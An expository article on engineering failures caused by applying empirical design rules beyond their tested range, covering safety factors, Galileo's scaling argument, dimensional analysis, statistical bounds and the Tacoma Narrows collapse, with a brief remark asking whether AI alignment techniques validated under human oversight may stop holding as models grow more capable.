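# Engineering disasters from applying design rules beyond their tested range, and what they imply for AI alignment

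## What a design rule is and what its tests cover

A design rule is a formula, limit or practice that engineers use to decide whether a design is safe. Some design rules follow from the physics of how a part breaks. Many others rest on tests and past success, so engineers have reason to trust them only in similar conditions. Several of the best-known engineering disasters came after people applied a rule in different conditions, among them the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge in 1940, the break-up of two de Havilland Comet airliners in 1954 and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

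A steel rod holding up a weight stretches, and it springs back when the weight is removed as long as the stress (force divided by cross-sectional area) stays below a certain level. Above that level, called the yield stress, the rod stays stretched. Missouri S&T's *Allowable Stresses and Loads*, a set of university notes that cites a 1989 textbook, gives a simple design rule that sets the maximum stress at between 0.45 and 0.60 of the yield stress for a part in tension, and at 0.40 for a part in shear. A rod loaded to the 0.60 limit would yield at about 1.7 times its working load (1/0.60), and a rod loaded to the 0.45 limit at about 2.2 times.

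A safety factor is the load that engineers calculate a part can bear, divided by the load they expect it to meet. For European airliners it is normally 1.5. Under *CS 25.301 Loads* (2016), part of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's certification rules, a manufacturer works out the largest loads it expects in service (the limit loads), multiplies them by 1.5 and shows that the structure can bear the resulting loads for at least three seconds.

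The safety factor has to allow for weak batches of metal, rough workmanship, loads somewhat above the forecast and calculation errors. Its size is partly convention. *A history of the safety factors* (2011), an article in *The Structural Engineer*, notes how odd it is that engineers compute loads and stresses to 0.01% and then add a margin of 50 to 100%. A safety factor also covers only one kind of failure, so a factor of 1.5 against a wing spar snapping under a heavy load does not provide the same margin against the spar corroding.

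### How engineers justify a design

Most of the evidence for a large structure comes from calculation, because testing everything would cost too much. *Proof of Structure* (2014), the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to aircraft manufacturers, treats proof by testing alone as impractical in most cases. But a manufacturer may rely on calculation only for kinds of structure where experience has shown the method to be reliable. According to the FAA, the intent of this condition has not changed since the early 1940s. The agency accepts simple textbook formulas when the path of the load through the structure is clear. For a complex modern airframe, it considers a computer model reliable only once full-scale tests have validated it. So even calculation from theory usually depends on tests.

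Tests on specimens give engineers a strength and also its scatter. BSI's *BS EN 1990:2002+A1:2005* (2005), the British text of the European code on the basis of structural design, has an annex on how to turn such tests into a number for design. (The clauses described here are from that earlier edition; BSI's *EN 1990-1:2023+A1:2026* (2026) is a later revision.) The engineer looks for a "characteristic" strength, a value that only about 5% of pieces should fall below:

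characteristic strength = mean × (1 − k × V)

V is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and k depends on how many specimens the laboratory tested. Suppose the mean is 100 and V is 0.10. With three specimens and no earlier knowledge of the scatter, k is 3.37 and the engineer may count on a strength of 66. With ten specimens, k falls to 1.92 and the strength rises to 81. With an unlimited number, the strength would be 84.

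Testing more specimens therefore improves the estimate of the scatter, but gives no information about conditions that nobody tried. An engineer who breaks a thousand beams at 20 °C learns nothing about how a beam behaves at −20 °C. In the code, BSI limits a test result to the specifications and loads that the tests considered, and asks for further evidence, from earlier tests or from theory, before anyone extends it to others.

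A proof test is a single loading above the working load, done to show that a structure is strong enough. Its advantage is that engineers test the finished structure rather than a stand-in. Petroski (2007), an engineer and historian at Duke University, describes a famous proof test of Robert Stephenson's Britannia Bridge, which opened in Wales in 1850 and carried trains through wrought-iron tubes, the longest spanning almost 500 feet. Stephenson thought the tubes might need chains to help hold them up, and built tall towers to carry the chains. He left the chains out after a line of locomotives stood on the bridge and the tubes barely sagged. The test showed that the tubes could bear the weight without chains, but it covered only one loading, in that day's weather.

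Engineers also argue from the record of similar designs. The 1995 edition of the American Concrete Institute (ACI) code for structural concrete, *Building Code/Commentary 318/318R*, lets the sponsor of an unusual system present its data to the building official if its adequacy has been shown "by successful use or by analysis or test". The code therefore treats successful use as equal to analysis or testing. The institute's commentary adds that new methods and materials must go through a period of development before a code covers them specifically. Much of what engineers call established practice began that way.

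John Roebling's rules for suspension bridges show the process from the start. Early suspension bridges often lost their roadways in the wind, and British railway engineers gave up on them. Roebling, working in America, studied the failures. He concluded that storms were the main danger and, as Petroski recounts, gave his bridges heavy decks, girders and trusses for stiffness, and diagonal stay cables to limit movement. His Niagara bridge of 1855 was the first suspension bridge to carry trains. His bridges stood, and engineers came to trust suspension bridges. Over the half century or so after the Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883, they left out first the stays, then the deep trusses, then the width and weight of the deck, until the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed.

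Theories about Engineering's *Interrelationship of Success and Failure in Mechanical and Structural Engineering Design*, a summary of an earlier book by Petroski, describes a design as a hypothesis. Confidence in a feature grows as more structures use it. A design that goes beyond what has worked before still has a small probability of failure, which only time can reveal.

Success is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a standing bridge shows only that no load so far has exceeded its strength, not how much strength it has to spare. A bridge with a real safety factor of 3 looks the same from the road as one with a factor of 1.05. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that engineers rarely know the actual stresses in a structure, rarely monitor its deflections and, because most structures never collapse, generally do not know its real reserves of strength. They can judge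 pipe networks and spillways better because they can watch how these perform.

### The tested range

An empirical rule is a design rule that engineers justify mainly by tests and past success, not by explaining the mechanism. Such rules are respectable and common. For example, disturbed air shakes the tail when a wing nears its stall, and EASA acknowledges that methods for predicting loads of this kind have very little theory behind them.

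The tested range of a rule is the span of conditions, such as sizes, temperatures and numbers of load cycles, in which engineers have checked it. If a laboratory has tested beams 20, 40 and 60 cm deep, applying the resulting formula to a beam 50 cm deep is interpolation, and applying it to a beam 2 m deep is extrapolation. Interpolation is usually safer because test results on both sides constrain the formula, but it can still go wrong if something changes abruptly between the tested values.

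Extrapolation is also routine and necessary in engineering. When an aircraft manufacturer checks its load calculations in flight, EASA generally does not expect the test flights to exceed about 80% of limit load. The manufacturer extrapolates from there to limit load and has to justify doing so.

A regime variable is a quantity whose change takes a design outside the tested range and can introduce a new failure mechanism. Painting a beam a colour that was never tested has no consequence, but changing its depth, temperature or age beyond the tested range may matter, depending on how the beam fails. A purely empirical rule doesn't explain how the beam fails, so engineers can't tell from the rule alone which of these changes matter.

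### Galileo's scaling argument

The classic case comes from the opening pages of Galileo's *Two New Sciences* (1638), reproduced in Fowler's *Galileo on Scaling*. The book begins in the Venetian shipyard, where an old workman has explained that the yard uses heavier scaffolding and bracing to launch a big ship than a small one, because the big ship might break apart under its own weight. Sagredo, one of the three speakers, thinks this must be a superstition. He argues that geometry doesn't depend on size, so if a small machine is strong enough, a large one with the same proportions should be too.

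That is a design rule, and Galileo's spokesman, Salviati, replies that it is false. If every dimension of an animal doubles, its volume, and so its weight, increases by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, but the cross-section of each leg bone increases only by a factor of 2 × 2 = 4. Every square centimetre of bone then carries twice the load.

With invented figures, chosen to make the sums easy, let a bone with a cross-section of 5 cm² carry 20 kg, and let bone of this kind crush at 16 kg per cm²:

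| Scale | Weight carried (kg) | Cross-section (cm²) | Load per cm² (kg) | Safety factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 160 | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 1,280 | 80 | 16 | 1 |
| 10 | 20,000 | 500 | 40 | 0.4 |

A comfortable factor of 4 is gone by the time the animal is four times as tall.

Galileo worked out the same result for a rod that sticks straight out of a wall. Doubling every dimension makes the rod 8 times as heavy and doubles the distance at which its weight acts, so the bending effect at the wall rises 16 times. Resistance to bending grows with the cube of the thickness, so it rises only 8 times, and the rod is again twice as close to breaking. For a given material and given proportions, there is therefore a largest rod that can hold itself up. A builder who wants a longer one has to change its proportions. Thickness must grow with the square of the length, so a rod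 twice as long must be four times as thick, which makes it 32 times as heavy.

Galileo held the material constant, so the large bone is as strong per square centimetre as the small one. Sagredo's rule still fails because the relative importance of the loads changes with size. Surfaces scale with the square of length and volumes with the cube, so forces on the bulk of an object, such as its weight, matter less as it shrinks (Peterson, 2002). A small model's own weight hardly matters, so a builder who tested only small models would find Sagredo's rule confirmed every time.

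Size is the regime variable here only because bones break under weight. Simplicio, the third speaker, objects that whales are far bigger than elephants and manage well. Salviati answers that water holds the whale up. Someone with only a table of land animals could not have known that the limit on size would not apply in the sea, because that requires knowing what causes the limit.

### Three ways out of the tested range

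The most visible way to leave a tested range is to raise a known variable above the values tested (or lower it below them, if the danger lies in cold or thinness), as with a longer span, a heavier aircraft or a higher speed. EASA's list of design changes significant enough to bear on the need for new flight measurements includes a large change in the aeroplane's size and a significant expansion of its flight envelope, the set of speeds and altitudes at which it may fly. Anyone with the test records can spot such a departure by comparing the new value with the tested limit.

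A new combination of familiar values is much easier to miss than a single value outside the tested range. Suppose a laboratory tests a joint at temperatures from −10 to 30 °C and at loads from 20 to 100 kilonewtons, but runs all its heavy loads in summer. A joint that carries 90 kilonewtons at −5 °C is within both ranges, but the laboratory has never tested a heavy load in the cold. Testing cannot close every such gap. EASA names about ten quantities that test points for flight loads should take into account, including speed, altitude, weight, fuel, flap setting and whether the landing gear is up or down. With only two settings each, ten quantities make 1,024 combinations. Engineers fly the ones they think will matter, and how well they choose depends on how well they understand how the loads arise.

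A design can also leave the tested range because the test specimen differs from the product. The loads and temperatures may all match, while the specimen was smaller than the real part, newer, better made or gripped differently at its ends. BSI asks test planners to identify any difference between specimens and product that could influence the results. It also lists influences that tests may not cover, including duration, scale and environment, and asks that the calculation account for them. The FAA includes the representativeness of the test article among the things to review before interpreting the data. For large helicopters, the American rule, eCFR's *§ 29.307 Proof of structure*, requires the proof to account for the structure's operating environment. These ways of leaving the tested range can overlap, since a quarter-scale model is a different specimen and also a smaller value of a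 known variable. Differences between specimen and product are still worth checking for separately, because engineers may have recorded a tested range that they never tested on the product itself.

An AI alignment technique is a method of training or checking an AI system so that it does what its developers intend. Developers are validating these techniques while people can still check most of a model's work, and may keep relying on them when people no longer can. It is an open question whether a model's capability relative to its overseers (the people or systems that judge its work) is a regime variable in the sense used here.

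## Why a rule that fits its tests can fail outside them

A structure can usually fail in more than one way. A column under a heavy weight may crush, buckle or split, and it will fail in whichever way needs the smallest load under the given conditions. That way of failing is called the governing mechanism, and it limits the load the column can carry. The other mechanisms don't affect the result of an ordinary strength test, because the column fails before they can act.

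### A change of governing mechanism

Blocks of a hypothetical material can fail by crushing or by cracking. A block crushes at a stress of 100, whatever its size. It cracks at 400 divided by the square root of its size, so larger blocks crack more easily. Engineers test blocks of sizes 1 to 4. The smallest would crack at 400 and the largest at 200, but they all crush at 100 first. The engineers conclude that the strength is 100 at any size, apply a safety factor of 1.5 and allow a stress of 67.

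| Size | Crushing stress | Cracking stress | Real strength | Real safety factor at the allowed stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 100 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.5 |
| 36 | 100 | 67 | 67 | 1.0 |
| 64 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.75 |

The rule fits every test and stays correct up to size 16, four times the largest block tested. Beyond that, the real safety margin shrinks, and blocks larger than size 36 fail at a stress that the rule allows. More tests at sizes 1 to 4, or more accurate ones, would not have helped, because strength at those sizes does not depend on cracking.

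The real strength is the smaller of the two stresses, so adding a second mechanism can lower it but never raise it. If the engineers are right about crushing, their rule therefore gives either the correct strength or one that is too high.

Plastic gas pipe posed a similar problem, because the way it fails can change with time. ASTM, an American standards organisation, has a method for rating such pipe. A laboratory keeps samples under steady pressure and records how long they last, over at least 10,000 hours (about 14 months). It plots the logarithm of the stress against the logarithm of the time to failure, fits a straight line and extends it to 100,000 hours (about 11 years). The line is a good guide only if the pipe keeps failing in the same way. *PE gas pipe here today here tomorrow*, a paper on polyethylene pipe, explains that a change in the slope would mean that failure had switched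 from ductile to brittle and that the pipe would be weaker at 100,000 hours than the original line predicts. The standard now requires a check that the slope does not change.

*Brittle-Like Cracking in Plastic Pipe for Gas Service* (1998), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, concludes that the American rating procedure may have overrated much of the plastic gas pipe made from the 1960s to the early 1980s. The board had investigated several explosions that followed brittle-like cracking, including one that killed six people in Waterloo, Iowa, in 1994. The Waterloo pipe failed where it joined a steel main, so the rating may not have been the only cause.

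Engineers also extrapolate the strength of heat-resistant steels for power stations to 100,000 hours. For some of these steels, the Japanese authorities have lowered the allowed stresses several times as results from longer tests came in.

### Similarity and dimensionless groups

To check whether a design lies within a tested range, engineers should often compare dimensionless groups rather than size in metres. These groups are combinations of variables whose units cancel out, such as the ratio of a beam's length to its depth. A physical law cannot depend on whether people measure in metres or feet, so it must be possible to write the law in terms of such groups.

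According to the Buckingham pi theorem, if a result depends on n variables that involve k independent dimensions (such as mass, length and time), then the result in dimensionless form depends on only n − k dimensionless groups. The theorem is named after the American physicist Edgar Buckingham, who published it in 1914, although Sterrett notes in *Physically Similar Systems*, a history of the idea, that others had proved a version years before.

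Galileo's animals make a convenient example. Whether an animal of a given shape crushes its own leg bones depends on four variables: its density ρ, the strength of gravity g, its height L and the crushing strength of bone σ. They involve three dimensions, which leaves 4 − 3 = 1 group:

Π = ρgL/σ

Doubling the height doubles Π and halves the safety factor, as Galileo found. But an animal twice as tall with bone twice as strong has the same Π and safety factor as the original. Buckingham called two systems physically similar when the same equation describes both. An engineer can learn about one such system by testing the other.

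A case can therefore lie far outside the tested sizes without being an extrapolation. *Data-Adaptive Dimensional Analysis for Accurate Interpolation and Extrapolation in Computer Experiments* (2023) compares a triangle with sides of 5 cm and 3 cm to one with sides of 5 km and 3 km. Both have the ratio 3/5, so they are the same case for a rule that depends only on that ratio. Galileo's whale is similar, because floating in water affects its bones much as a very small g would.

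The English engineer William Froude used this reasoning to predict from models how ships would behave. The naval architect John Scott Russell had built and tested many small models and decided that they could not show how a large ship would behave. Froude compared model and ship at equal values of what is now called the Froude number, v/√(gL), where v is the speed and L the length. A 1/16-scale model has to move at a quarter of the ship's speed, because √(1/16) = 1/4. According to Sterrett, full-scale trials of HMS *Greyhound* confirmed the predictions Froude made from a 1/16-scale model.

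Even so, the model was not similar to the ship in every respect. Friction depends on another group, the Reynolds number, which is density × speed × length ÷ viscosity. In the same water, a model 1/16 as long and a quarter as fast has a Reynolds number only 1/64 as large. Naval architects have to allow for friction separately, which they can do only because they know it matters.

### A group that never varied

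Suppose that a result y depends on two groups:

y = 5 × Π₁ × √Π₂

In every test, Π₂ happens to equal 4. Since √4 = 2, the data follow y = 10 × Π₁ exactly. The engineers fit that formula, which omits Π₂. The constant 10 includes the effect of Π₂ but looks like a property of the material. If they build something for which Π₂ is 1, the true result is 5 × Π₁, half of what the formula predicts.

Osborne Reynolds came close to this situation in 1883. *Lurking Variable Detection via Dimensional Analysis* (Del Rosario, Lee and Iaccarino, 2017) describes how he measured the loss of pressure in water pipes. He made two pipes of different diameters from the same material, and varied the speed and temperature of the water. His results fell roughly on a single curve when he plotted them against the Reynolds number. But he needed a correction for Henry Darcy's measurements, which came from pipes of several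 materials, including lead, glass and cast iron. He attributed the difference to the roughness of the cast iron.

The missing dimensionless group is the height of the roughness divided by the diameter of the pipe. It has little effect in smooth, slow flow but matters once the flow becomes turbulent. Reynolds's two pipes had the same roughness, so his results could not have shown its effect. Testing a small model with an ordinary surface can mislead in the same way. Physics Today's *Dynamic similarity the dimensionless science* explains that a model is geometrically similar to the real thing only if every length is in proportion, including the surface roughness.

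A missing variable can sometimes be detected even if it never changes. If the pressure loss, in dimensionless form, depends only on the Reynolds number, then doubling the diameter and halving the speed should leave it unchanged. If it does change, the list of variables must be missing one that has units, such as the height of the roughness. Del Rosario and colleagues turned this idea into a statistical test and tried it on simulated experiments. The test cannot detect a missing variable that is itself dimensionless, such as an angle. It also works only if the missing variable affects the results in the tested range, so it would not detect resistance to cracking in the blocks of sizes 1 to 4, which crush at 100 whatever that resistance is.

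The pi theorem also doesn't identify which groups matter. *AI Buckingham* (2026), which presents software for finding useful groups from data, points out that the theorem allows infinitely many equivalent sets. Engineers have to choose the variables before they begin, based on what they think causes the failure.

### What statistics can and cannot show

Statisticians express the uncertainty of a forecast as a prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result with a stated probability, usually 95%. For a straight line fitted to n tests, the interval at a new value x is

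predicted value ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/S)

Here s measures the scatter of the tests about the line, x̄ is the average of the tested values, and S is the sum of their squared distances from x̄. The multiplier t is a little over 2 for a dozen tests. The last term under the root grows as x moves away from the data, because a small error in the slope of the line produces a large error far from the tested values.

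Suppose the laboratory crushes twelve blocks, four each at sizes 1, 2 and 4. The average strength is 100 at each size and the scatter is 5. The engineers can fit these results in several ways, and each gives its own 95% interval:

| Form of the rule | Interval at size 4 | Interval at size 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength does not change with size | 89 to 111 | 89 to 111 |
| Straight line against the number of doublings in size | 88 to 112 | 77 to 123 |
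| Straight line against size | 88 to 112 | −59 to 259 |

At size 4 the three intervals are almost the same, and the tests give no reason to prefer one form to another. At size 64 the intervals are very different. The real strength there is 50, which lies outside the first two. The third includes 50 but also negative strengths, so it is no use for design.

Each prediction interval is calculated on the assumption that its own form holds at every size, so it allows for error in the line's level or slope, but not for the line turning downwards at size 16. It therefore understates the error when the form is wrong, even though it widens away from the data. The choice of form also matters in later regressions on the O-rings, the rubber seals in *Challenger*'s booster rockets.

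Often the only data are a run of successes. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the formula 3/n, where n is the number of trials, comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the formula to surgeons who have had more than 30 cases without a particular complication. Even with 24 trials, it gives 12.5%, close to the exact figure of 11.7%. So 24 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about one in eight. Showing by this method that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

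The bound is often too pessimistic when engineers know more than the count of successes. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using all the available information, and warns that bounds chosen to be conservative can backfire in later calculations. For example, if 24 blocks of size 4 hold at a stress of 67, an engineer who knows that such blocks crush at about 100 would put the chance of failure far below the bound of 12%.

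The bound may be far too optimistic for a different kind of block. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, an extract from a statistics textbook, explains that the formula requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure. The 24 successes are evidence about blocks of size 4. A block of size 64 will crack every time under the same stress, but we couldn't predict that from those successes.

### What a safety factor covers

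The allowed stress of 67 is below the average crushing strength by more than six times the scatter, which leaves ample room for ordinary variation. Engineers can choose a sensible safety factor for this variation because tests measure its size.

The tests contain no information about how large a factor cracking would require. For the invented blocks above size 16, the required factor is a quarter of the square root of the size, which is 2 at size 64, 4 at size 256 and 10 at size 1,600. No fixed factor is enough at every size. A factor of 1.5, for example, only delays failure from size 16 to size 36.

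The delay is still useful. *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) compares safety factors with methods that calculate the probability of failure, and concludes that the two complement each other and that safety factors are indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. At size 30, the factor would help an engineer who had never thought of cracking. But the engineer does not know how far the protection extends, so being protected is a matter of luck. A factor on the load may also do little if the new mechanism depends mainly on something else, such as temperature.

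In 1993, European codes were coming to rely on partial safety factors, which apply separate margins to loads and materials. Thorburn and MacArthur argued that year that too much emphasis on these factors disguises the real risk, because the greatest danger to the public comes from gross errors in design or construction. Overlooking the governing mechanism is arguably such an error, and raising a factor from 1.4 to 1.5 does not correct it. *Reliability based structural design* notes that probabilistic methods should in principle cover every uncertainty, but that in practice engineers still add other safeguards, such as designing the structure so that local damage does not bring down the whole.

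### Limits of the argument

A rule backed by theory can still fail, because the theory can leave out a mechanism too. Galileo's scaling argument assumes that strength per square centimetre does not change with size. That assumption fails for the invented blocks above size 16 and for real materials that follow a size-effect law, such as concrete. Someone who relied on Galileo's argument in these cases would make large members thicker and still overestimate their strength. A theory still helps because its assumptions are explicit, so other people can look for the one that is wrong.

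Many empirical rules also work far outside the range in which they were tested. In *Two New Sciences*, Galileo has Sagredo measure a long hanging string by timing its swings. The time of a swing grows with the square root of the length. While the long string swings 20 times, a thread one braccio long (roughly an arm's length) swings 240 times, which is 12 times as many, so the string is 12² = 144 braccia long. Someone who had tested the rule only on short threads would get the right answer, because gravity governs the swing at both lengths.

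Even the rule for the blocks holds at four times the largest size tested. Its failure at size 64 depends on the figures chosen for cracking. If blocks cracked at 4,000 divided by the square root of their size, the rule would hold up to size 1,600, and the laboratory's results at sizes 1 to 4 would be the same. The theory explains how a well-tested rule can fail, but not how often this happens, which has to be estimated from the historical record.

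## Tacoma Narrows, a bridge designed for static wind loads

The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, over an arm of Puget Sound in Washington State, opened in July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. *Revisiting the Galloping Gertie* (Cheruku, 2018) reports that the design allowed for winds of 120 miles per hour. Because the pressure of a steady wind rises with the square of its speed, the bridge was under only about an eighth of its design pressure that morning. The designers had a sound theory of how the bridge would bear a steady push from the side, but it failed by twisting, which they had not considered.

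### Deflection theory

A suspension bridge's roadway hangs from cables that change shape easily. A heavy load near one end pulls the cable down there and lets it rise elsewhere. A stiffening truss, a deep steel framework along the roadway, spreads a local load over a long stretch of cable. *Theory and History of Suspension Bridge Design from 1823 to 1940* (Buonopane and Billington, 1993) identifies the motion of early suspension bridges in the wind as a main reason engineers adopted the truss.

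Engineers at first worked out the size of the truss as if the cable kept its shape when traffic crossed. The Austrian engineer Josef Melan dropped that assumption. His deflection theory allows for the fact that the cable sinks with the deck, and that a tight cable resists being pulled out of shape. In a common modern notation, the bending moment M in the truss (the bending effect it has to resist) is

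M = M₀ − h × y − (H + h) × v

M₀ is the bending moment that the same traffic would cause in a plain beam with no cable. H is the cable tension due to the bridge's own weight, h is the extra tension due to the traffic, y is the sag of the cable at that point, and v is the distance the deck sinks. The older theory leaves out the last term. On a short, light bridge the omission hardly matters, but on a long, heavy one H is so large that a small v removes much of the bending from the truss.

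*Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists the bridge's properties for a computer simulation, and these figures show how little the girders mattered under steady loads. Suppose half the main span rises and the other half sinks, in a single wave. The cables resist in proportion to their tension, which is about 117 million newtons for the pair. The corresponding figure for the girders, their bending stiffness × (2π/span)², is 1.7 million newtons, between 1 and 2% of the total. Girders ten times as stiff would have raised the total by only about 13%. An engineer who looked only at these numbers would reasonably conclude that a deep truss was a waste of steel.

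Leon Moisseiff, an engineer working for New York City, translated Melan's work and applied it to the Manhattan Bridge of 1909, which has trusses 25 feet deep on a span of about 1,470 feet. The George Washington Bridge of 1931 has a span more than twice as long, but Othmar Ammann left out nearly all the stiffening and relied on the bridge's weight instead.

*Suspension Bridges Under the Action of Lateral Forces* (Moisseiff and Lienhard, 1933) extended the theory to wind from the side. When a steady wind pushes the deck sideways, the hangers lean, and the deck's weight pulls it back like a pendulum. The cables therefore carry part of the wind load to the towers. On a long span their share is large, so the deck needs less sideways stiffness and can be narrower. PDHonline, a publisher of courses for engineers, describes the paper as the theoretical basis of the Tacoma design.

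### A longer, narrower and lighter deck

Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, first proposed a span of 2,600 feet with trusses 25 feet deep, at a cost of $11 million. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* (2022), the federal Public Works Administration reportedly thought this too expensive and urged the state to consult Moisseiff, who lengthened the span to 2,800 feet and replaced the trusses with solid steel girders 8 feet deep, set 39 feet apart. The contract price fell to about $6.4 million.

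| Bridge | Main span (ft) | Depth of truss or girder (ft) | Span ÷ depth | Span ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate (1937) | 4,200 | 25 | 168 | 47 |
| Bronx-Whitestone (1939) | 2,300 | 11 | 209 | 31 |
| Tacoma Narrows (1940) | 2,800 | 8 | 350 | 72 |

The Golden Gate Bridge already had a span 1.5 times as long, but the proportions of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge were new, and no bridge of its length had been so light. American Heritage's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Falling Down* gives the roadway's weight as 5,700 pounds per foot, compared with 31,590 for the eight-lane George Washington Bridge.

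Three engineers reviewed the design for the state in August 1938. They had no time to check the stresses in the cables and stiffening trusses, but said they had full confidence in Moisseiff. They acknowledged that the deck's narrowness was unprecedented, but argued from deflection theory that drivers' comfort was the only limit on it, because a deck would sway enough to bother drivers before it was overstressed. To support the use of shallow girders, they cited the George Washington Bridge, which had no stiffening truss. They thought the span could safely be even longer. Another reviewer recommended a wider deck but said he was not qualified to check a long suspension span, and the state kept Moisseiff's dimensions.

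### The bouncing bridge

The deck moved in the wind before the bridge opened. Waves ran along it, and drivers saw oncoming cars disappear into the troughs. The motion had little obvious connection to wind speed. Cheruku reports waves of 48 inches in winds of 3 to 4 miles per hour, and says the deck sometimes stayed still in winds of up to 35 miles per hour.

The engineers had some warning. According to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, they heard in the summer of 1939 that the new Bronx-Whitestone Bridge was moving in similar but smaller waves. When they asked Moisseiff, he confirmed that two of his recent bridges moved this way, but he apparently had no remedy to suggest.

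Few people thought the bridge was unsafe. Eldridge told a newspaper that changes in temperature alone could raise or lower the centre of the span by 10 feet, and that the design could therefore withstand a four-foot bounce with a large factor of safety. This was a fair answer about the stress in a deck displaced by four feet, but he did not address whether the motion might grow.

The state installed hydraulic buffers between the deck and the towers, diagonal ties between the cables and the girders at mid-span, and steel ropes that anchored the side spans to concrete blocks. The ropes snapped in the first storm. The state also hired Frederick Farquharson, an engineering professor at the University of Washington, who tested a 54-foot model of the bridge. He suspected that the flat sides of the girders were causing the motion, and suggested either cutting holes in them to let the wind through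 or fitting rounded shields to guide it past. The state chose the shields and ordered the steel in early November.

Farquharson was at the bridge on the morning of the 7th. The deck was rising and falling about 38 times a minute, in waves about 3 feet high. Shortly after 10 o'clock the motion suddenly changed, and the two halves of the main span began to twist in opposite directions, about 12 times a minute, until the roadway tilted 45 degrees each way. Three people who had been in cars on the span crawled to safety. Just after 11 a 600-foot length of roadway broke away, and most of the rest of the main span followed within minutes.

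### The 1941 report

Ammann, von Kármán and Woodruff (1941) reported to the federal government the following March in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*. Von Kármán was a leading aerodynamicist. Ammann had designed the George Washington Bridge and had worked with Moisseiff on the Bronx-Whitestone, so he was judging a practice he had helped to establish.

STRUCTURE magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* prints the board's fifteen conclusions. The board found that the materials and workmanship were of high quality and that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces, including wind, that engineers usually considered. It attributed the failure to oscillations, which were possible because the deck was extremely flexible and had little capacity to absorb dynamic forces. It warned that the usual stiffness criteria for static forces do not necessarily apply to dynamic ones.

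The board also reported that engineers knew wind had destroyed much lighter and shorter suspension bridges, but had not realised that the same forces would affect "a structure of such magnitude". They had assumed that the bridge's size would protect it, although it was far more flexible than any other long span.

The members doubted that any of the remedies under discussion, including more stay ropes from the towers, could have made up for that flexibility. They were less certain about the shields, which the state had just ordered. They considered the evidence on vertical motion inconclusive, but found some evidence that streamlining would have made the deck less stable against twisting, so the shields might have made things worse.

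### Torsional flutter as negative damping

A swinging structure normally comes to rest because friction in its joints and materials removes energy from every swing, an effect engineers call damping. Air usually adds to the damping, but above a certain wind speed the air around some shapes supplies energy to the motion instead. If it supplies more energy than friction removes, the total damping is negative and the swings grow. In a twisting bridge deck, this is called torsional flutter.

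MIT OpenCourseWare, in notes for a mathematics course, reduces the process to one equation. With θ for the angle of the deck,

θ″ + (b − a) × θ′ + ω² × θ = 0

Here θ′ is the rate of twisting, θ″ is the rate at which θ′ changes, ω sets the natural frequency, b is the structure's own damping, and a is the wind's contribution, which depends on wind speed. The size of the swings is proportional to e^((a − b)t/2), where t is time, so the swings shrink when a is less than b and grow when a is greater than b.

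Suppose, with invented figures, that friction removes 5% of the swing in each cycle. A disturbance dies away if the wind adds 4%, but if the wind adds 8%, the swing grows by about 3% a cycle. At that rate, a twist of 1 degree reaches 45 degrees after about 130 cycles, or 11 minutes at the frequency Farquharson timed. The strength of the steel does not affect this calculation. It determines how large a twist the bridge can survive, but a twist that keeps growing will exceed any limit.

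The energy comes from air flowing past the deck. Tacoma's deck had an H-shaped cross-section, with the roadway as the crossbar and the solid girders as the uprights. Air separates from the edge of the windward girder and rolls up into a vortex, a spinning mass of low-pressure air that pulls the deck towards it. As the vortex drifts across the roadway, it pulls first on the windward half and then on the leeward half. Whether these pulls assist or oppose the twisting depends on how far the vortex travels during one swing.

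Song and colleagues describe a calculation by Larsen in 2000, which put the threshold at a wind speed of about

U = 4 × f × B

where f is the twisting frequency and B the width of the deck. Below that speed the vortices take energy out of the motion, and above it they put energy in. With f at 0.2 cycles per second and B at 12 metres, the threshold is 9.6 metres per second, or about 21 miles per hour. The wind that morning was roughly twice as fast.

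The deck itself had almost no resistance to twisting. In Song and colleagues' model, it provides about one eight-thousandth as much torsional stiffness as the cables. Designers who checked only steady loads had little reason to notice this.

There was experimental evidence for negative damping from the start. Scanlan's *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity* (2002) cites a section of the 1941 report on wind-tunnel tests at Caltech, in which a Professor Dunn found that the aerodynamic damping of a twisting model of the deck changed from positive to negative as the wind rose. Scanlan's *Modern Approaches to Solution of the Wind Problems of Long Span Bridges* (1976) reported the same change for many other bridge decks.

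### The dispute over resonance

Many physics textbooks instead attribute the bridge's twisting to resonance. Wind passing a blunt object sheds vortices alternately from its two sides, at a regular rate. If that rate equals a natural frequency of the object, each vortex pushes at the right moment and the oscillations grow, as when someone pushes a child on a swing. A fluid mechanics textbook published in 2016 still gave this explanation.

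In 1991, Billah and Scanlan rejected this account in *Resonance, Tacoma Narrows bridge failure, and undergraduate physics textbooks*, chiefly because the frequencies do not match. Cheruku repeats the calculation, taking the shedding frequency as about 0.11 × wind speed ÷ girder height. A wind of 42 miles per hour and girders 8 feet high give 0.85 cycles per second, which he rounds to 1, but the deck was twisting at about 0.2 cycles per second. By the same formula, the two frequencies would have matched in a wind of about 10 miles per hour.

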